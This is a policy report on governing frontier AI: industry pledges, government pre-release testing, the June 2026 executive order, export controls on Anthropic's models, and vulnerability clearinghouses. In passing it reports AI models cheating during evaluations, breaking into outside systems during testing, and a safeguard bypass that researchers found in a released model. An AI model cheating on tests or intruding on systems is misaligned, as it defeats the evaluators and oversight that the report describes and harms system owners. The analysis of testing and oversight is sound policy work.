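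Who bears the harm may explain the contrast. An explosion wrecks the company's plant, injures its staff and makes the news, so good safety advice from other members saves it money. Routine emissions mostly harm neighbours, who may not notice. If this is right, AI companies will follow through more readily on pledges to protect their own model weights than on pledges to keep their test agents out of other people's systems.

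These studies mostly cover a programme without outside checks. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The September accord includes outside auditors from the start, so the poor results on pollution don't apply directly to it. They are more relevant to the 2023 pledges.

### Government programmes for toxic emissions

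The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set much clearer goals in its 33/50 programme, which in 1991 asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The agency's final record, EPA (1999), lists the goals as met and exceeded.

But the programme measured cuts from 1988, three years before it began. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 review by Congress's auditing agency, found that 40% of the reductions so far came before the programme began, and that companies outside it had reported 26%. Because these shares may overlap, the reductions that participants made after the programme began were between 34% and 60% of the total. Participants would presumably have made some of those anyway.

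Later researchers disagreed about how much. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, reviewed the studies. An early one found that participants cut toxic emissions by more than non-participants did. Several later ones found little or no difference, which two of them attributed to the rule that let companies count their earlier cuts. Other researchers found that companies that had already been inspected were more likely to join and to reduce their emissions, as the theory would predict if an inspection makes the threat of enforcement feel real.

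Griffiths and colleagues, who all worked at the EPA, also ran their own test of a programme in Ohio. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative, in which they would set their own five-year goals and report each year in return for publicity and technical help. Forty-four accepted, and nine other facilities joined without an invitation. The researchers matched participants with similar non-participants and compared how each group's emissions changed between 2003 and 2012.

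Air emissions fell significantly at invited facilities, whether or not they joined. Companies may have taken the invitation as a sign that the state was watching them, and this may have mattered more than the promise. The fall may also have happened anyway, because Ohio chose the facilities for their high emissions in 2005, and unusually high figures tend to fall back on their own. Participants did cut emissions covered by the Clean Air Act significantly more than non-participants, so joining may have had some further effect where the law already applied.

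Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones kept their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and significantly less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

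Their other main finding was that facilities followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is hard to reconcile with the simple model. Selection may partly explain it, because a threat pushes reluctant companies into signing, and those companies will do the least afterwards. Managers may also take a promise more seriously when they feel they chose it. The finding suggests that a government gets more from inspecting companies regularly than from threatening them shortly before a signing ceremony. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

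### Two programmes for computer security

The closest precedent for the AI pledges is the Secure by Design pledge that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, launched in May 2024. Makers of business software promised a good-faith effort towards seven goals within a year. The goals, listed in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*, included eliminating default passwords, expanding multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password), getting more customers to install security patches and publishing a policy for outsiders who report flaws.

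These goals are far more specific than a promise to keep model weights in an "appropriately secure environment". But CISA let each company decide how to meet and demonstrate them. A company could act on all its products, or act on a few and publish a plan for the rest.

The pledge began with 68 companies and had 367 signatories by July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). There is less evidence of results. Six months in, Jack Cable, who helped to run the pledge at CISA, told The Record that it had "exceeded expectations", and signatories described significant improvements. Around the same time, Ellis, in *Secure by Design From Pledge to Practice*, thought the impact had been limited because some signatories were not transparent, though he credited Google, Tenable and Trend Micro with showing progress. CISA collects the companies' reports on a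 web page, *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, with a disclaimer that it endorses none of them.

All of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the pledge or from companies describing themselves. As 33/50 showed, real improvements among participants can be weak evidence of a programme's effect. Multi-factor authentication was already spreading before 2024, so a useful study would compare signatories with similar software companies that never signed.

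Bright Defense argued that buyers can use the list of signatories to choose suppliers. That would raise the reputational term in the model, but only if careful companies are more likely than careless ones to be on the list. King and Lenox warned that an industry standard can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad performers look alike. A list of 367 names with no outside check is vulnerable to this problem. Buyers would learn more from the individual progress reports than from the list.

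The US government gave up on a voluntary approach to pipeline security. For years the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipelines as well as screening airline passengers, relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines, although it had the legal power to issue binding directives. In May 2021 a criminal group attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that required only a password.

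Less than three weeks later, TSA ordered critical pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to name a security coordinator available at any time. A second directive in July required specific defences. Operators complained that it was too rigid, and a year later TSA rewrote it to set out the results it wanted and let operators propose how to achieve them. So binding rules can also let companies choose their methods, and an agency can revise them fairly quickly.

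In the model, p was low before the attack because TSA showed little sign of using its power, and the attack raised it to 1. One breach can't prove that the guidelines achieved nothing across the industry. The directives are also hard to evaluate, because TSA imposed them on the most critical operators at the same time, which left no similar group for comparison.

The speed of the response depended on powers that Congress had granted long before the attack. The federal government responded more weakly to a similar shock in July 2026, when AI models broke into outside systems. It settled on voluntary tests and a new pledge, probably in part because no agency had a comparable power ready to use against AI developers.

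### How far AI resembles these cases

Unlike the chemical industry, AI has very few leading developers, which should help. With six companies, each can watch the others, and one company's breach is more likely to lead to a law that binds them all. The US nuclear industry's self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, is an encouraging precedent. King and Lenox cite work by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

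But the nuclear industry had two other advantages. Regulation limited competition between its companies, so a plant could spend more on safety without losing business to a rival. The industry also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. AI developers compete fiercely, and the task force that oversees the September accord has not announced any penalty it could impose.

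The pace of AI also weakens the threat of legislation. A chemical plant runs for decades, so its owner has to care about a law that might arrive in five years. An AI developer may replace its best model several times before Congress passes anything, and may reasonably care more about a lead today than about a distant law. Slow-acting programmes suit AI poorly for the same reason. Griffiths and colleagues describe one, Strategic Goals, in which participants outperformed non-participants only in the programme's later years.

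Outsiders can see little of AI companies' security, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. A law already required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, and researchers needed those reports to show that the programme wasn't reducing pollution. AI security has no equivalent public record. A theft of weights may leave no visible trace, and Anthropic's own test incidents went unnoticed for months. In the model, q is close to zero for failures like these, however much a company would suffer if the public found out. Requiring companies to report security incidents would raise q even if every other promise stayed voluntary.

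The model predicts that most of the six companies in the September accord will name an auditor and set up an internal team by 31 December, because both steps are cheap and easy to observe. A pledge alone gives companies little extra reason to defend weights against a foreign intelligence service, since doing so is expensive and almost invisible from outside.

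## Government testing of AI models before release

If outsiders can't see how dangerous an AI model is, a government can ask to examine it before its release. In this pre-release testing, staff at a government body use the model, try to get it to do harmful things and tell the developer what they found.

A pledge doesn't give the government access to a company's models. When six companies signed the September accord, each promised to monitor its own models, and the government learned nothing new about any of them. An audit checks a company against a standard, so a company could pass even if its model can break into a bank. Licensing goes further than testing, because a developer without a licence can't release its model. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has no licensing power, but in June 2026 Commerce used export law to much the same effect.

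### How a test works

First, the developer gives CAISI access to the model. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. A released model refuses most requests to help with an attack, so a tester who used only that version would learn how well the refusals work, but not what an attacker could do after getting round them. With the safeguards reduced, testers can test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks, and whether it could act on its own in ways people would struggle to control.

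Testing a model takes more than running through a list of questions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Evaluators have to try many set-ups to find the one in which the model performs best. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Models can also cheat, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and NIST lists cheating among CAISSI's research subjects.

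A test is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that breaks into a realistic network has the ability to do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different set-up or more time.

In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that the government's earlier evaluations of AI models involved "a lot of hand holding", with companies explaining what they expected a model to do. By May 2026, the official said, the government felt ready to test a model without that help.

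After testing a model, CAISI gives the developer its findings, and the developer decides what to do about them. The Next Web notes that the centre can't delay or block a release, demand documents or make a company submit a model.

Even a perfect pre-release test would cover only some AI security risks, mainly misuse. It wouldn't show whether a company guards its model weights well, and it could come too late to prevent accidents during development. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a government that saw each model a month before launch could have missed the danger.

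### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration openly dismissed AI safety when it took office, and observers expected it to shift the centre's focus to speeding up AI, but the testing continued.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made officials more interested in testing models before release. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the agreements allow tests before release, further assessments afterwards and joint research. The department had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI strategy of July 2025.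 Meta, which later signed the September accord, was not among the five companies.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is a respectable number for a small office, but it is unclear how many of the evaluations took place before release. The centre also evaluates foreign models that are already public, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and nobody has published a breakdown.

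The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which either side can abandon at any time. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Companies had reasons to sign anyway. The Next Web suggests that they wanted to show cooperation before Congress made it compulsory, though it adds that the administration's preference for light regulation weakened that threat. Testing is also a small burden for a developer, and government specialists know things about weapons that a company can't easily learn. In June OpenAI publicly called for a stronger centre. It probably saw some benefit in the testing, although it may also have preferred the testers to a regulator.

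### The executive order of June 2026

The administration first planned a longer review, also voluntary. A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days to study a new model before its public release. Trump called off the signing hours before the announcement, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, played a key role in the delay and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

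Trump signed the new version on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has three parts:

- **Classified benchmarks.** The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities, and set the threshold above which it counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials.
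- **A voluntary framework.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it releases the model to trusted partners, organisations that receive a powerful model early to strengthen their defences.
- **No licensing.** Nobody may read the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

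The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish. The order does not mention CAISSI, which had been testing models for almost two years. CAISSI's parent, NIST, has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary. The order covers only cyber abilities, so it adds nothing on biological or chemical weapons, which CAISSI's tests cover.

The cut from 90 days to 30 is a little smaller than it looks. The 90 days would have ended at the public release, but the 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model. If the partners have it for some weeks before the public release, the government gets those weeks too. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered one week would still comply with the order.

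The argument for a short period is that a three-month delay can set a developer far back in an industry where the best model changes several times a year. The Brennan Center replies that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is and how to fix it, and that the fix itself takes time. Thirty days is tight for all of that. More importantly, the order has no procedure for what happens after the 30 days. If the government has found a serious problem and the developer still wants to release the model, section 3 gives the government no way to stop the release.

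The bar on licensing is also narrow. It limits only how officials may read section 3 and doesn't change their powers under other laws. A clause at the end of the order prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. These limits affected Anthropic ten days after the order was signed.

### How the government closed and reopened access to Anthropic's models

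In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for general use. Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials, and the president agreed that it was serious, according to Sy and Hudgins, reporting for PBS.

The same day, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff.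 Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all users, and it did so that night.

The government has published little about what Amazon found. Anthropic argued that other models, some of them open-source, could do the same things, and many security experts who had seen Amazon's report agreed that the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed a letter protesting that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that some specialists in export law doubted whether the government had the authority to issue the order.

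CAISI had little to do with any of this. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities, and that his office seems to have tested the model only days before the closure. The decision came out of "a war of influence" among people close to the president, including Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter but apparently had less influence.

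On the following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but according to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, negotiated with Lutnick, and officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns (Fortune (2026)). About two weeks after the closure, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Fortune (2026)). On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes this to safeguards that Anthropic had added. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the episode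 lasted 18 days.

It is hard to know how much security concerns drove the decision. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since February, when the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk because it wouldn't let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Allies of the administration denied that the feud played a part. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This gives the denial some support, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

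The testing programme is therefore less voluntary in practice than in law. No law requires a company to submit its model, but every developer now knows that officials can take a product off the market within hours, so a company will think hard before it turns down a request. OpenAI complied with the request it received.

This threat can make the testing programme work better only if cooperating with the testers makes a company safer from the threat. Anthropic had a testing agreement, and CAISSI had apparently just tested the model, but this didn't protect the company. The new safeguards and access to Bessent and Wiles seem to have helped. So the episode gave developers some reason to fix flaws quickly and a strong reason to stay on good terms with the White House, but much less reason to value CAISSI's tests.

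If CAISSI had found the flaw in Fable 5 before launch and been able to delay the release until Anthropic fixed it, customers would never have lost a product they were already using. But a power to delay releases based on test results would be licensing, which the June order disclaims.

### Secret tests and secret rules

A week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the order into effect. The centre would keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Amrith Ramkumar first reported this in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June, in "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", which Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites as its source.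 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

The halt was not quite complete. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model that Hugging Face later used to investigate its break-in. Z.ai released that model on 16 June, so the centre must have finished the assessment after the instruction. Perhaps the administration made an exception for Chinese models, whose weaknesses it has less reason to keep secret. In November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

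The framework for voluntary testing is also secret. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use or a starting date. Officials briefed selected companies. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before their briefing, and that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join the framework.

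Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued several federal agencies for the records, Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government then handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents. The refusal came in a letter from Cairncross's office, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

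Some of this work should be secret. A developer that knew the exact test problems could train its model on them, which would make a good score meaningless. A detailed account of how a model broke into a simulated power grid could also help someone attack a real one.

Neither reason applies well to the framework. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, which covers how a developer asks for a decision, hands over a model and protects its trade secrets. Reading it would help a small developer a good deal and a hacker hardly at all. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups from both left and right wanted the document published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. Companies that have read the rules can plan their launches around them, which gives them an advantage over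 smaller competitors that have to guess what the rules are.

In late June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its test results again "to the extent possible". In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and didn't ask for classified findings. He argued that open results help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

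British practice suggests that at least some findings can be made public. The UK's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models, and Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities it found. Those documents list none from CAISSI. Either CAISSI found less or it kept its findings private, and an outsider can't tell which. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". When test results are secret, the public has to trust the testers on the same basis.

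### Who the testers answer to

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. He had given up valuable stock and moved across the country for the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no official reason for Fall's resignation. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

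In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials who asked not to be named said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News published on 8 November.

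Critics fear that the White House will soften or withhold findings that embarrass AI companies. The Associated Press contrasts CAISSI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. CAISSI's supervisors now include Cairncross, who helped stop its reports and whose office refused to release the framework documents.

Supporters of the move say it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June provide some evidence for this. The testers had examined the model and their director knew the technical facts, but the officials making the decision were elsewhere in the government and paid little attention. Staff who report directly to those officials may find it easier to be heard.

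Distance from political leaders probably matters less than it seems. The British institute is close to them too. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But some of its findings reach the public through the developers, so politicians would find it harder to hide a bad result. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a CAISI finding, but outsiders could not easily discover this while the reports stay unpublished.

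### Money, staff and a place in law

CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress provided $10 million of it, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's total, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

IFP estimates that an experienced technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, CAISI could pay for about 43 people if it spent nothing on computing power or offices. IFP used staffing at similar bodies and interviews with people who run evaluations to calculate what the centre would need to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to it. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, describes a larger centre that could also warn the president directly in an emergency.

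| Funding level | Dollars a year |
| --- | --- |
| CAISSI in fiscal year 2026 | about 15 million |
| Most that the AI Security and Innovation Act could offer | 20 million |
| A minimal centre, as estimated by IFP | 26 million |
| The president's request for fiscal year 2027 | 27 million |
| A fully equipped centre, as estimated by IFP | 84 million |
| The draft Great American AI Act | 100 million |
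| The Federation of American Scientists' proposal | 67–155 million, plus 155–275 million to set up |

Both organisations want a bigger centre, so their estimates may be too high. But the administration's own request is nearly double the current budget, and IFP notes that officials prepared it before they had seen Mythos Preview.

Other agencies are also short of people. The June order relies on CISA, which the Brennan Center says has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It also gives a leading role to the Treasury, which has experience protecting banks but little in testing AI.

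Much of the set-up cost in the Federation's proposal comes from security. Some tests require a model's weights, so the government has to store a copy, which gives thieves another target. The Federation proposes a computing facility at level 5 on RAND's security scale, cut off from outside networks. Frontier developers are reportedly at about level 3. Until such a facility exists, testers who want to avoid adding to the risk of theft will have to use models on the developers' machines and do without some of the deeper tests.

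More money would not have given CAISI a say in June, because nobody in government or industry is legally required to listen to it. No statute lists its tasks either, but the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write its current work into law. The bill's sponsors wanted more than $20 million for the centre, but House spending rules stopped them. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War or State, because NIST's parent department, Commerce, mainly promotes business.

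The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft stalled because it would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Some other draft bills would make government evaluation compulsory.

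A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, since few researchers will leave a well-paid job for an office that could close. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the smaller bill the centre could do what it already does, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". But a law that only lists the centre's tasks would leave the White House free to choose its director and stop its reports. Requiring the centre to publish unclassified results, after a delay for developers to fix what the testers found, would cost very little and do more for its independence than a larger budget.

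## Sharing vulnerabilities and giving defenders early access

A government test can show that a model can break into widely used software, but the software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. Governments can help by passing reports of specific flaws to the people who can fix them. They can also help defenders get a powerful model before attackers have a comparable one.

### How coordinated disclosure works

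Coordinated disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it later. A typical case runs like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and writes a report that lets someone else reproduce it.
2. The researcher sends the report privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many vendors at once, a neutral coordinator can step in.
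3. The vendor confirms the flaw and decides how urgent it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a fix, and the two sides agree on a publication date, often about 90 days after the report.
5. The vendor releases the fix, and one side or the other publishes the details.
6. Users install the fix.

Researchers who find a flaw can give the vendor 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. The deadline puts pressure on vendors, some of which would otherwise leave flaws unfixed for years. The delay gives defenders time to act before attackers can learn a working method from the publication. This arrangement depends on attackers being unlikely to find the same flaw during the 90 days.

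AI makes that assumption less safe, and it also overloads the people doing step 4. Suppose the volunteers behind a popular program can fix 10 flaws a month and usually receive 8 reports. Researchers with a new model start sending them 60 a month. After three months, the volunteers have fixed 30 flaws and have 150 waiting. Less than a month later, the first 90-day deadlines pass without a fix. Publishing on schedule would help attackers, but waiting would leave users exposed to anyone who runs a similar model on the same code.

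This is a realistic worry for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its maintainers are often volunteers without the time or money to secure it, as Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) points out. In 2021, a single open-source bug left hundreds of millions of devices vulnerable. Step 6 has also become riskier. A hacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the vendor fixed, and AI speeds up that comparison, so users have less time than before to install fixes.

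On 15 July 2026 CISA, the NSA and their British, Dutch and Japanese counterparts published guidance for vendors on setting up disclosure programmes. The guidance encourages transparent processes for receiving, evaluating and fixing reported flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. It would help vendors who ignore reports or handle them badly, but it wouldn't do much for a volunteer with 150 reports waiting.

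### The federal clearinghouse

The White House order of 2 June 2026 addressed the overload more directly. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Participation is voluntary.

The clearinghouse's first job is to coordinate scanning. Two banks and a software company might each pay to run an expensive model over the same open-source code, then send its maintainers three reports of the same flaw. If they tell the clearinghouse what they are scanning, they can divide the work. The clearinghouse also has to validate flaws so that maintainers don't waste days on false alarms, decide which flaws need fixing first, and help distribute the patches.

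*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, is the fullest public account of how Gold Eagle works. Gold Eagle collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE, an existing platform where researchers, vendors and coordinators work on a flaw together. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE and has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Both the center and CISA already sort flaws into categories of urgency instead of scoring them numerically. Gold Eagle therefore adds bulk intake and sorting of reports to a long-established process for handling them.

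There is much less information about results. The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws, but gave no figures. Officials declined to name the participating companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data or how the project would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection matters because a central list of unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief.

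Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts thought the government's promises overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first. That seems about right. In the example of the volunteers, removing duplicates might cut 60 reports a month to 30, which is an improvement but still three times what they can handle. The clearinghouse can't order anyone to fix a flaw, so the excess reports will be dealt with only if someone supplies engineers. A White House official told reporters that a team from industry and government was working to "triage, prioritize and fix" flaws. If that team writes many patches, it may be the most useful part of the project, but the launch statement described the system as using the government's existing resources.

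The administration could settle much of this by publishing the number of flaws fixed and the typical time from report to patch, neither of which would help an attacker.

### Why companies may not want to share

A company that reports a flaw in its own systems creates a record that it knew about the flaw. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that submissions to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

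The main protection for companies that share threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. When a company shares this information with the federal government and meets the law's conditions, the law protects it from liability for sharing and from antitrust claims. The law also exempts the information from public records requests and preserves legal privilege, so the company's confidential legal advice stays confidential.

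However, K&L Gates warns companies against assuming that the law covers Gold Eagle submissions. A report sent through a university-run platform might not count as sharing with the federal government, or might have to go through a designated federal process first. A separate programme for critical infrastructure information protects submissions from public records requests and regulatory use, but only if the government has validated them.

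The 2015 law is also close to expiring, because its current extension ends on 11 December 2026. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions, with brief lapses between them. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

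The legal worry is reasonable for a bank describing flaws in its own network. It is probably smaller for a company reporting a flaw in someone else's open-source code, which is the kind of report AI scanning produces in bulk. A permanent law that named the clearinghouse would remove most of the doubt in both cases and, unlike most proposals in this area, has strong industry support.

Antitrust is a weaker objection. Competitors may worry that regulators will treat information sharing as collusion, but the US antitrust agencies advised in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. A description of a software bug contains no information about prices. An agreement between AI developers to delay their products would be much harder to defend, and a law about threat information might not cover it.

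Companies also complain that information flows one way, from them to the government. The AI Action Plan proposes a two-way arrangement. As IFP describes it, banks, utilities and similar organisations would report AI-enabled attacks and flaws to a central body, which would alert the others so they could patch their systems.

Such a body needs people whom infrastructure operators know and trust, and CISA has most of those relationships. But CISA is not on the White House's new AI task force, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said its absence could make it harder for the group to work with operators.

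### Early access for trusted partners

Instead of reporting flaws one at a time, a developer can give trusted partners access to the model before its public release. The partners use it to scan their own code, fix what they find and report flaws in other companies' products through ordinary disclosure.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing.

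The government was poorly prepared. The White House hurriedly formed a task force, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Only some federal agencies had access to the model. According to IFP, CISA, which would have to advise hospitals and power companies on the threat, still did not have access weeks after the model's release.

How much the partners gained depends on what the model could do that other models couldn't. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding flaws.

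Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in the code, while exploiting it means building a working attack. Attackers need to do both, but defenders mostly need to find flaws, because they can fix them without building an attack. A working exploit still helps defenders by proving that a flaw is serious and helping them choose what to fix first. Epoch AI's review therefore supports Anthropic's decision to keep the model away from attackers more clearly than it supports the claim that partners gained a large advantage.

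The head start was also short. A seven-month lead from April would have ended around November even if Anthropic had kept the model private. But the company made Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available about two months after Mythos Preview. Defenders can scan a great deal of code in two months, although many organisations take longer than that to test and install patches.

Early access also creates a risk, because every new partner gives intruders another way in. The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview got in through an outside vendor. A programme with 500 partners would protect more systems than one with 50, but it would be harder for the developer to supervise.

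### Who gets chosen

Early access to a model has commercial value, so it matters who decides which organizations get it first. A bank that can test its systems two months before its rivals is safer during that time, and a security firm with early access can advertise it. In April, Anthropic chose the recipients. The June order invites developers to choose partners together with the government, during or after the period of up to 30 days when officials can examine a model.

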